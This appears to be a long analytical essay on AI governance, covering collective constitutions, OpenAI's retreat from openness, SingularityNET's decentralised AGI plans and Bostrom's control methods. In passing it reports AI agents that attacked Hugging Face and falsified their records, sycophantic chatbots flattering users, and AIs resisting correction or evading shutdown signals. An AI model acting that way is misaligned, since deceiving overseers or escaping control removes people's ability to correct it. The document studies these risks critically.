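Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked people for their values more directly in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution, trained a model to follow it, and compared it with a model that followed Anthropic's own constitution. The two models did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias across nine social categories.

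The votes revealed two groups with different opinions, and the researchers kept statements that both supported, so the result was closer to an overlap than a blend. The constitution left out both a proposed rule that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Goertzel and Pitt would have wanted the two groups to talk until they found a rule that preserved what each cared about most. Leaving the dispute out also doesn't settle it, because the model must still respond when a user asks about a case where liberty and the common good conflict.

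In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) came closer to blending. They built a system at Google DeepMind that reads the written opinions of a small group and drafts a statement the whole group might endorse. The members criticise the draft, and the system revises it. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments, which covered political questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

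That is a modest advantage over human mediators, but a program can serve far more groups. The participants could judge whether the statement represented their views fairly, which is the test Goertzel and Pitt set for a blend. But they wrote to the machine rather than to one another, so they lacked the personal contact that was supposed to make the South African method work. Agreeing on a paragraph about the voting age is also much easier than agreeing on the permanent goals of a powerful AGI.

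### AI and collective judgement

Most people use AI by asking a chatbot for advice, often about a disagreement with somebody else, rather than through a system designed to find common ground. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. They also ran experiments with about 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own. Participants who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, and they rated the flattering answers as better.

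These experiments measured people's immediate reactions, so the lasting effects could be smaller. Still, they suggest a more personal version of Goertzel and Pitt's worry about like-minded groups. In 2012, someone who wanted agreement had to find people who shared their opinion, whereas a chatbot can provide it on any subject at any hour. People who enter a discussion certain they are right will be harder to bring to a blend of views.

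AI may also reduce the number of different ideas available to blend. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 language models each write a metaphor about time 50 times. Most of the answers fell into two clusters, comparing time to either a river or a weaver. The experiment didn't measure any effect on what users believe, and similar metaphors are harmless. But if models are equally alike when people ask them about politics or ethics, someone who consults several of them for a second opinion may get the same opinion from each. Heylighen thought a healthy global brain needed its members to try different strategies, which would be difficult if they all took advice from the same few models.

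## OpenAI's founding argument

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its founders argued for sharing the technology and relying on many AIs to restrain a dangerous one, two ideas that AGI builders had proposed years earlier. They were much better placed than OpenCog to carry out this plan because their backers had pledged $1 billion. OpenAI now keeps its strongest models closed, and its reasons for the change are relevant to whether openness can last as AI becomes more powerful.

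### The case for many AIs

Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, suggested starting the laboratory to Elon Musk in May 2015. He wrote that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. A month later he proposed using AI to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". These messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails released through a lawsuit and by OpenAI.

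Elon Musk feared that Google, which owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, would control the only powerful AI. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of a dinner where the founders discussed whether a few corporate AIs or many independent ones would be safer. They chose many, because the AIs could check one another.

Musk and Altman explained this to the journalist Steven Levy in an interview about the launch. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes their main answers in a critical essay, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Combined with the emails, they give an argument in five steps:

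1. People will develop AI whatever anyone does.
2. If one company or person has the only very powerful AI, nothing can counteract it when it goes wrong or its owner misuses it.
3. Most people are good, and together they can contain the few who aren't.
4. If everyone has an AI that extends their own will, most AIs will serve good people and will contain the rest.
5. AI should therefore go to everyone, and an organisation with no shareholders to enrich is well placed to distribute it.

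The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. This step assumes that AIs do what their owners want, which is much of what Friendly AI was supposed to achieve. Goertzel and Pitt at least wanted their AGIs to share ethics and inspect one another's thinking, whereas Altman relied on the owners being good. The step also assumes that defence is about as easy as attack. A city can contain its criminals partly because each can do only limited damage, but a million well-meaning people with AIs might not stop one person from releasing a new virus.

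Altman told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. The launch announcement was more cautious. Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and the OpenAI team wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish and that OpenAI would share any patents. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", a passage that *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and *Introducing OpenAI* (Durusau, 2015) reproduced on the same day.

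The version now on OpenAI's site (2015) ends at "possible", without "safely". Alexander's quotation, six days after the launch, also lacks the word, so OpenAI may have removed it almost immediately. Privately, the founders had never planned to release everything. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

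The founders' two ideas closely resemble Hibbard's case for open source and Omohundro's society of AIs, but the resemblance doesn't show that the founders borrowed them. Neither the 2015 and 2016 emails in the collection nor the launch announcement mentions Hibbard, Omohundro or Goertzel. The two circles did overlap, since Peter Thiel, one of OpenAI's first donors, had earlier funded the Singularity Institute. But the founders could have reached both ideas independently, because anyone who fears that Google will own the only powerful AI might well think of having several, and programmers in Silicon Valley already knew open source well.

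### Alexander's reply

Alexander thought the founders were worrying about the wrong danger. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. His argument has five premises:

1. Building an AI without making sure that it is safe is faster than building it carefully.
2. If researchers publish what they know, anyone with enough computing power can build the strongest AI that their work allows.
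3. The least careful person will do so first, while careful people are still testing.
4. In a hard takeoff, that person's AI will become overwhelmingly powerful before anyone can respond.
5. If control is difficult, the AI will have goals that its maker didn't intend, and it will resist correction.

If all five are true, publication lets the least careful person decide everyone's future. If takeoff is slow and control is easy, Alexander agreed that OpenAI's plan makes sense, because many people will have similar AIs and nobody can gain too much power by owning the only one. The value of sharing therefore depends on two unknowns:

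| | Control is easy | Control is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Sharing prevents a monopoly | Sharing spreads faulty AIs, but people may have time to correct them |
| **Hard takeoff** | Sharing helps a malicious person who gets there first | Sharing helps a careless person release an AI that nobody controls |

Alexander paid least attention to the scenario that best matches events so far, a slow takeoff in which AI is hard to control. AI has improved over years rather than days, and developers still struggle to control it, as OpenAI found when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Openness has both drawbacks and benefits in that scenario, and Alexander's essay doesn't show which are larger.

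He had two main reasons for taking a hard takeoff seriously. Evolution took about 20 million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to reach nuclear weapons. He also suspected that once researchers had discovered the basic principles of intelligence, perhaps at the level of a cow, they could reach human level and beyond mostly by simulating more neurons.

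Hibbard answered Alexander in March 2016. He wrote that a signal needs about 2.6 steps to cross a mammal's brain network, across a 10,000-fold range of brain volumes. The number stays constant because neurons in larger brains have more connections, so adding neurons may get harder as an AI grows. Both men were arguing from analogy, and each was partly right. Developers have made AI far more capable by enlarging neural networks, as Alexander expected, but each large step has taken months or years and a lot of money.

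Hibbard also rejected the assumption, shared by Alexander and OpenAI's founders, that a slow takeoff would produce many AIs of roughly equal power. He expected the few institutions that could afford the first human-level systems to pull further ahead, because the systems would earn money to buy more intelligence, which would earn still more money. If he was right, publishing research wouldn't be enough to create the balance of power the founders wanted. He also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good if Dr. Good's work was secret.

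Alexander doubted that a monopoly was dangerous enough to justify the risk. He argued that the government could break up a company that slowly became too powerful. The company could prevent this only if its AI became more powerful than the armed forces before officials noticed, and an AI that could do that would be very dangerous to publish. This argument is strong against the fear of a sudden coup, but weaker against Hibbard's main fear, that a company would gain power gradually by persuading voters and influencing its regulators.

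OpenAI's existence could also be a danger, whatever it published. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that a credible competitor gave DeepMind a reason to hurry, and that sharing results would help create other competitors that might care less about safety. The founders wanted to prevent one company from dominating, so they could hardly avoid adding to the competition.

### The retreat from openness

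Alexander's essay reached the founders quickly. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded them a critic's message that linked to it. Sutskever replied within the hour, accepting that open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous builder if there was a hard takeoff and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

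Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the company's side of its dispute with Musk, quotes the email in its main text but stops just before that remark. The omitted words show that openness was partly a way to attract researchers, who like to publish and could earn far more elsewhere.

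Brockman gave a softer version in public when a fact-checker for *Wired* asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He answered that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He also repeated the argument that many AIs of about equal ability could keep a bad actor in check, though he didn't claim to have all the answers.

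OpenAI put the expected change into its Charter in 2018. In his testimony to Congress (2018) on 18 April, Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI, described the Charter as recently published. OpenAI wrote in it that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that it would instead share more research on safety, policy and standards. This is close to the selective openness that Bostrom had recommended.

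The first real test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in a text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the trained model because of concerns about malicious use and release a much smaller one. In May, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release. According to MIT Technology Review, the first version was 8 per cent of the size of the full model and the next was about a quarter. OpenAI released the full model that November.

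The staged release gave researchers time to study GPT-2. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that they found its writing could be as credible as *New York Times* articles, but OpenAI found no malicious use of the available versions. OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model before it released its own. Withholding a model therefore delayed others by months at most, because the method was public and training was still affordable.

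GPT-2 was the last large language model that OpenAI released openly for almost six years. In 2020 the company offered GPT-3 as a paid service running on its own computers. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it also withheld details of the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but kept its strongest models closed. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger open-weight model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

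The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra go further, because they limit who may use a model as well as who may copy it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI thus kept the most dangerous abilities for people it had selected, whereas Altman's answer to "Dr. Evil" in 2015 had been to give AI to everyone.

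### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and sued it in 2024. Fortune (2024) quotes his complaint that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, which began investing in the company in 2019. He also accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves from what was meant to be a charity. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted more than $130 billion returned to OpenAI's non-profit arm and both men removed from their posts.

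Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the nine jurors had an advisory role, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and dismissed the claims. The jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) explains. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit appeals court, and news reports had not mentioned a ruling by early October 2026.

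The verdict therefore does not address whether OpenAI owed the public open research. The emails weaken Musk's complaint about closed source, since he had agreed to less openness within a month of the launch. But his exchange with Sutskever was private, and people who joined or supported OpenAI because of its public statements hadn't seen it.

### Safety, money and competition

Safety was a reason for the retreat from the beginning. Sutskever wrote his email in January 2016, about a year before OpenAI decided it needed billions of dollars, so he can't have invented the argument to justify taking investment. But safety doesn't explain everything OpenAI kept closed. The company never released GPT-3's weights, even after other developers had published better models and secrecy could no longer protect anyone. Commercial habit or indifference seems a more likely reason.

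OpenAI's need for money became urgent in 2017. Sutskever reported that researchers could combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, so a laboratory needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware to stay competitive. He wanted to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. By OpenAI's account, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, but it came to expect costs of billions of dollars a year, and investors who supply that much usually want something that rivals can't copy for free.

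The founders also realised that openness could help Google, the company they feared most. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, told Musk that publishing might make things worse if a laboratory couldn't match Google's spending, because Google could copy any advance almost immediately and apply it on a much larger scale. Musk had already raised a similar worry about China in July 2017. Both concerns undermine the original plan to spread power by sharing research.

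Competition can also push a company towards openness. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. OpenAI released gpt-oss seven months later. The limits on Astra are harder to explain commercially, since OpenAI is turning away customers who would pay for Astra's full abilities. OpenAI might still be protecting its reputation or avoiding liability.

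These explanations overlap. OpenAI sought investors because computing was expensive, and having investors gave it more reason to protect its research. As its models became stronger, the original safety argument also became more relevant. The evidence suggests that the founders expected safety to require secrecy eventually, and that money and competition made them adopt it earlier and more broadly than safety alone would have justified.

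Changes in the company's wording are weaker evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing, which now says the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The Charter of 2018 used almost the same sentence and promised safe AGI in the next one, so the omission does not necessarily mean a retreat from safety.

### What OpenAI tried

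OpenAI gave up open research after about three years and its purely non-profit structure after about three and a half. The founders had seen the non-profit as protection against the temptation to put shareholders first, so the second change affected more than the company's finances. Investors and employees now own most of OpenAI, though its lawyers argued at the trial that a non-profit foundation's board still runs it.

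The company also tried to limit racing by promising in its Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful project that came close to AGI first. Tech Brew reports that notes by Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, describe this promise as his main safety demand during the 2019 Microsoft deal. As the deal closed, he learned that Microsoft could veto a merger with such a project. OpenAI has never announced acting on the promise, so nobody knows whether the company would keep it.

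Broad access has been the most successful part of the plan. By March 2024, OpenAI said, hundreds of millions of people were using its free service. Altman still presents broad access as a way to spread power, and in its public policy agenda (2026) OpenAI promises to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". But ChatGPT's users all depend on the same few models, and OpenAI can change those models, monitor how people use them or close an account. Access therefore doesn't give users independent AIs that could counterbalance OpenAI's.

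OpenAI helped create several AI companies of comparable strength, partly by competing with Google and partly because some of its staff left to found rivals such as Anthropic. This prevented the monopoly that Musk feared, but nobody has yet tested whether these companies' AIs would restrain a bad AI.

The boldest part of the plan, giving everyone an AI more intelligent than people, is also untested. GPT-2 did little harm, but it was far too weak to show whether a much more capable model would be safe to release. Alexander's warning is untested for the same reason. According to The Decoder, Altman now thinks the worries about releasing GPT-2 were exaggerated, though he credits the episode with giving OpenAI its policy of releasing AI in steps.

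## SingularityNET and decentralised AGI

When OpenAI was new, Goertzel recommended it on a web page about transparent AI but pointed out that it hadn't committed to staying open in the long term. In 2017 he launched SingularityNET, which aimed to run AGI on a worldwide network that no company or government owned. He had wanted something like this since the 1990s. In his 2026 debate with Shapira, he recalled that the arrival of the web had convinced him that AI should be decentralised in the same way, with parts on machines all over the world and nobody in control of the whole.

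### How the marketplace works

SingularityNET is an online market for AI services. NuNet, a company that grew out of the project, says anyone can use SingularityNET's software kit to turn a program into a node and put it online. The owner lists the service on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and check. Customers search the list and pay with the network's digital token.

The services can also hire one another without needing a human to arrange it. The Innovator (2017) described how they would do this through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. If a customer asked for a summary of a lecture in Chinese, the service that took the job could pay a second service to transcribe the speech and a third to translate it, then write the summary itself.

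The second version of the white paper, by SingularityNET (2019), states that the benefits of AI should go to everyone and that the network should reward "beneficial players". CardanoCube's *About SingularityNET* carries a longer version of the passage, which calls this critical because the project hopes to play a central role in launching the Singularity. Each part of the network has a job in that plan:

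| Part | Intended benefit |
|---|---|
| Open marketplace | A few powerful institutions can't keep AI to themselves |
| Smart contracts | AIs can work together without a central controller |
| Ratings | Trustworthy services get more customers |
| Voting by token holders | The community sets the rules, not a single owner |

The ratings are a weak safeguard because customers judge how well a service did what they wanted. Someone who buys a thousand convincing scam emails may rate the service highly, and the victims can't rate it. Smart contracts are also limited, because they can enforce only written rules. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that AI agents may never follow all of people's unwritten rules.

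*AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025), an independent review, found that SingularityNET's blockchain handles listings and payments, but the AI runs on ordinary servers whose workings aren't visible on the blockchain, so customers often can't confirm an answer without repeating the computation. The review also found that decentralised platforms may have few ways to filter out malicious models.

### Hyperon and Goertzel's current position

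People can sell any kind of AI on the marketplace, but Goertzel hopes that an AGI of his own design will run on it. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, which should reach human level by learning both on its own and through human teaching and supervision. It predicts that large language models, and systems built around them, are too simple to become human-level AGI. Hyperon instead combines neural networks with logical reasoning and with programs that improve by a process like evolution.

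Goertzel told Shapira that his team had spent three years building the infrastructure to run Hyperon at scale and that it "now basically works". The team was still moving about two decades of prototypes onto it. One new prototype, OmegaClaw, gives a language model a permanent, searchable memory of what it has done and why. Goertzel was excited by how it behaved but said its advantages didn't necessarily show up on benchmarks. OmegaClaw gets much of its ability from standard language models, the technology that Hyperon was supposed to improve on.

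OmegaClaw can rewrite parts of itself. At first it made changes directly to the running system, but now it tries each change on a copy. This is a sensible precaution, but Goertzel described its purpose as making sure that the system doesn't kill itself, and a change that made OmegaClaw more selfish could easily pass that test. Its memory could help people notice such a change if the record is accurate, but some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned to falsify their records.

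Goertzel says he has now convinced himself mathematically that an AI above a certain level of intelligence could keep its goals stable as it modified itself, because it could simulate the effects of each change first. He has not found a proof for an AGI about as intelligent as a person. He has also tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would probably become compassionate even if it started out "kind of nasty", but admits he hasn't managed it yet.

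The risky period is therefore the one just after human-level AGI, when a decentralised network would have to keep people safe. That period could be short, because Goertzel expects human-level AGI by about 2029 and superintelligence within months of that. In 2010 he based his hopes for safety on progress slow enough for people to study each stage, and his newer forecast leaves much less time for the study he recommended.

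### The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

In March 2024 SingularityNET joined with Fetch.ai, which makes software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which runs a market for data, to form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. CUDOS, a smaller company that rents out computing power, joined later that year. According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, the three founding members agreed to merge their tokens by letting holders of the other two swap them for Fetch.ai's FET at fixed rates. They planned to rename the combined token ASI.

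The alliance lasted 19 months in its original form. According to The Block, Ocean Protocol withdrew its directors and resigned on 9 October 2025, saying that it needed independent control over the economics of its own token. A financial dispute followed. Unchained's *Ocean Protocol accused of dumping 120 million in Fetch.ai tokens* cites an analysis by the data firm Bubblemaps suggesting that Ocean had converted 661 million of its tokens into about 286 million FET. By 14 October, nearly 270 million of the FET, worth $120 million, had gone to the exchange Binance or to a private dealer.

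Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of making unauthorised transfers. He then offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify the people controlling the Ocean wallets. A news post collected on Bubblemaps' *Ocean Protocol FET dump* said on 24 October that Ocean would return about $120 million in tokens to settle the dispute.

As its supporters promised, the blockchain let outsiders trace the tokens from one wallet to the next, but only after the tokens had moved. Even a partner in the alliance didn't know who had authorised the transfers. A rogue AGI's payments might also be easy to trace, but only after they had been made.

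### Who controls SingularityNET

The best evidence about how SingularityNET is governed is the *Decentralization Blueprint*, a long internal review of who decides what, published in 2024 by a council the community elected. Two council members wrote most of it with a colleague they had appointed and an employee of the SingularityNET Foundation, the organisation that built the network. The council had publicly opposed the Foundation over the merger, so its members had reasons to be critical, but they were well informed and the Foundation had helped to set up their review.

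They found that the Foundation's leaders, Goertzel in particular, made its strategy "in a fully centralized manner". Nobody had the job of overseeing the ethics or safety of its decisions about AGI. The project spent growing sums on development and "almost nothing" on ethics and safety. The council also found almost no support for the marketplace among the community that was supposed to run it.

Control of the money was similarly concentrated. Half of each batch of newly created tokens went to the Foundation, 30 per cent to Deep Funding, a programme of grants for outside developers, and the rest to six smaller funds. But the Foundation also signed for the wallets of Deep Funding and four of the smaller funds, and approved their individual expenses. It therefore owned, or supervised the spending of, 94.5 per cent of the new tokens.

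The merger vote gave token holders little power. The Foundation negotiated the deal in private, announced it and asked them to vote yes or no. They had to decide before they could read the constitution of the organisation they were joining. Only the Foundation could call a vote, and it chose the voting rules. The council had a weak mandate, since fewer than 100 people had voted in its election.

Defenders can reply that this was a transitional stage. The project's stated aim is to hand over control gradually and finish in time for AGI, and a young network may need leaders who can act quickly. Mafrur agrees that a central foundation can make technical upgrades easier. Few companies would let elected critics publish such a frank account of their management. However, the 2019 white paper had promised holders a vote on major changes by the third year, and five years later the Foundation still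 decided which changes they could vote on.

### Ownership and computing power

A decentralised network still needs hardware to run on. Training a leading model requires data centres with enormous numbers of chips that exchange data very quickly, and the companies that own these data centres don't have to share them. Mafrur found that decentralised networks had far less computing power than the big technology companies, and wasted some of it coordinating scattered machines. If a few companies own the chips, they still decide which large systems get built, even when everyone owns the code.

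Goertzel admitted to Shapira that his projects need much more computing power. He doesn't expect to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic. He hopes to follow the example of Linux, with volunteers improving the code and the network using spare capacity on people's phones and laptops. This could work for running many small programs, but is less convincing for training a large model, because the machines would spend much of their time idle, waiting for data to arrive from one another over home internet connections. Goertzel's best answer is that a more efficient design won't need so much training, but he has not yet built an AGI that could show this.

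In 2026 Goertzel was also setting up OpenBGI (BGI stands for "beneficial general intelligence"), which pairs a commercial company with a non-profit. He said OpenAI should have had this structure. He wants agreements between the two that stop investors from pushing out the non-profit once AGI arrives. OpenBGI would build applications on Hyperon, rent capacity on the decentralised network and probably be its largest customer. If so, the network would depend on business from another Goertzel company, even though it was designed to have no central owner.

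### Buying votes

Under SingularityNET's 2019 plan, each token carries one vote, and large decisions need 65 per cent of the votes cast. If the holders of a fifth of all tokens vote, 13 per cent of the total is enough to win, and one rich holder, or a few acting together, could supply that.

Quadratic voting, one of the options in the *Blueprint*, is fairer than one token, one vote. A person's votes grow with the square root of their tokens, so someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes instead of 10,000. But if that person secretly splits the tokens equally among 100 accounts, each account gets 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. The system works only if the network can tell people apart, and many blockchain users value being anonymous. The strongest defence of one token, one vote is that splitting a holding gains no extra votes.

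*A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that SingularityNET was researching two other methods. One would give weight to members' contributions. The other, liquid democracy, lets people pass their vote to somebody they trust, who can pass it on. Both could reduce the power of the rich, though under liquid democracy a few popular delegates might end up with most of the votes.

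AGI creates a further problem because services in the marketplace earn tokens, and tokens carry votes. A very capable AI, or its owner, could earn enough tokens to influence the rules that are supposed to restrain it, and the community's control over the AI would weaken as it became more useful.

### A network without an off switch

Goertzel told Shapira that running AGI without a central controller was either essential or "really scary", depending on how much one trusts Trump, Putin and Xi. He fears what a single ruler would do with AGI more than he fears an AGI that no ruler can stop. Decentralisation would keep a dictator from seizing the network, but it would also keep a safety team from shutting it down.

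The history of Ethereum, a large blockchain, suggests how users might repair a decentralised AGI. In 2016 a thief exploited a faulty smart contract, and most users agreed to adopt a new version of the record in which the theft had not happened. A minority kept running the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. Defenders of decentralisation can fairly say that the community fixed a serious mistake without a central authority, but the fix took weeks. The delay and the survival of the old version did little harm in the case of a currency. If a minority kept running a dangerous version of an AGI, however, the majority's repair might not protect anyone.

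For now this danger is mostly theoretical. SingularityNET is easy to correct because it is not yet very decentralised, and its services run on servers that their owners can switch off. That would change if Goertzel's team moved early AGI systems onto the blockchain it planned to launch around the end of 2026.

### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, also distrusts concentrated power. His 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism* argues for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software, rather than decentralising AGI. He called this approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for "defensive" or "decentralised". It doesn't require anyone to own or trust an AGI.

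Buterin and Goertzel agree about some of the methods. Goertzel told Shapira that replacing the world's software with programs that people can mathematically verify, as Omohundro has suggested, would be a very good idea, though he doubted that this would guarantee safety. They disagree about the off switch. In January 2025 Buterin proposed that the world prepare a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. This would work only if chips everywhere responded to a shared signal, and an AGI spread over everyone's laptops would be designed to keep running despite such a signal.

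Buterin's plan is easier to carry out in pieces, because clean air protects people even if nobody verifies any software. It is weakest against a superintelligence, which might find an attack that its defences don't cover. Goertzel's plan at least tries to influence what kind of superintelligence appears.

### What a fair test would need

Researchers could test the safety claim by running the same AI models on a decentralised network and under a single company. They would plant faulty and malicious services in each, then measure how many each caught, how long it took to stop them and how often it blocked harmless ones. The decentralised network would need many independent owners and enough real customers to make cheating profitable. Its community would also need the power to overrule the founders. As a simple sign of that power, the council proposed at least one case where independent checks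 had stopped a Foundation project on grounds of safety or ethics.

The ventures are far from this scale. Mafrur describes the use of SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol as "modest" and finds that many of their offerings differ little from what people can get elsewhere. The combined token had a market value of $541 million when Goertzel spoke to Shapira, but that reflects traders' hopes. Mafrur cites research showing that AI tokens rose after ChatGPT appeared, with peak gains of more than 41 per cent within two weeks, though ChatGPT used none of their networks.

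SingularityNET could run a small trial of its ratings with the services it has. It could secretly list a few that give good answers but leak customers' data, and see whether their ratings fall before many people have used them.

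## How the proposals sort into capability control and motivation selection

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. SingularityNET's founders wanted ratings to drive customers away from bad AIs, a form of capability control because it would limit what those AIs could do. Goertzel wants human teachers to give Hyperon good goals, which is motivation selection.

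### Bostrom's eight methods

Bostrom was trying to solve what he called the control problem. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), the legal philosopher John Danaher describes it as the problem engineers have when they create a superintelligence, or the earlier system that will grow into one. In another post, published by IEET, Danaher explains that engineers would have to apply either kind of control, capability control or motivation selection, before the AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too powerful for anyone to constrain.

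Bostrom listed four methods of each kind:

| Class | Method | What the makers do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Confine the AI so that it can affect the outside world only in restricted ways |
| Capability control | Incentives | Put the AI in a situation where behaving well helps it get what it wants |
| Capability control | Stunting | Limit the AI's intelligence or its access to information |
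| Capability control | Tripwires | Check the AI for signs of danger and shut it down if any appear |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | State the AI's goals or rules explicitly |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Give the AI such modest goals that it has little reason to affect the wider world |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Give the AI a way of working out what to value, instead of a finished list |
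| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Start with a mind that already has good motives and make it more intelligent |

Incentives are a form of capability control, even though they appeal to an AI's desires, because they leave its original goals unchanged. The AI behaves well because that is the best way to achieve those goals. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's notes on the chapter, quotes Bostrom's description of incentives as "strongly convergent instrumental reasons not to engage in harmful behavior".

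Friendly AI is a programme of motivation selection. Yudkowsky assumed in 2001 that nobody could forcibly constrain an advanced AI, so he couldn't rely on capability control. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives another reason to doubt capability control. Boxing, stunting and tripwires seem mainly to stall an AI, and somebody else's unrestricted AI may then overtake it. The notes compare this to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for a better solution but isn't one itself. They add that this view may be too pessimistic.

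### Where the distinction came from

Chalmers had made a similar distinction in his 2010 article on the Singularity, between internal constraints, which concern an AI's internal structure, and external constraints, which concern its relations with people. His main internal constraint was to give the AI good values, and his main external one was to keep it in a simulated world until people had checked that it was safe. He called the ideal version of this confinement, from which nothing could escape, a "leakproof singularity".

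Chalmers and Bostrom would classify some methods differently. Chalmers counted a limit on an AI's intelligence as an internal constraint because the limit is part of the machine, while Bostrom counted it as capability control because it affects what the machine can do.

Chalmers also described a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which the first advanced AIs would strongly dislike creating more AIs. People could study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next. He thought this was very far from foolproof but might improve the odds. Two years later, Goertzel and Pitt made much the same claim for their nine measures.

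In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined how to confine an Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions, and how to control its motives. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote one of their examples of why motives are hard to specify. Suppose an AI accepts that it is no crime to kill someone painlessly, for the sake of some other good, if that person would die within a microsecond anyway. The rule sounds reasonable, but the AI could exploit it by redefining millennia as seconds. A person would never think of doing this, so the people writing the rule might not think to forbid it.

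### Sorting the five proposals

Bostrom's scheme fits some of the builders' proposals much better than others:

| Proposal | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Both for the AI Nanny itself, and capability control for everyone else | Its makers choose its goals and limit its intelligence, and it stops others from developing dangerous technology |
| Open source | Neither directly | Outsiders can criticise the developers' work, but publishing an AGI doesn't limit it or give it goals |
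| Transparency and sousveillance | Neither directly | The public puts pressure on developers, who may then control their AGI better |
| Society of AGIs | Capability control through incentives | Each AGI behaves well because the others could punish it, as long as none is too strong for them |
| Global brain | Motivation selection | A young AGI learns its values from a large number of people |

The AI Nanny's seven mandates and inhibitions are mostly direct specification, but the inhibition against acts that a strong majority would oppose is closer to indirect normativity, because the machine has to predict what people would think. Domesticity hardly applies, since the AI Nanny is meant to watch over the whole world.

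The limit on the AI Nanny's intelligence looks like stunting, but it would depend on the machine's motives, because Goertzel wanted to maintain it through an inhibition against rapid self-improvement. Stunting would give the makers some protection if they got the AI Nanny's goals wrong, but if its motives failed, this limit could fail with them. A limit that the AI Nanny couldn't remove whatever its goals, perhaps one built into its hardware, would be a more independent safeguard.

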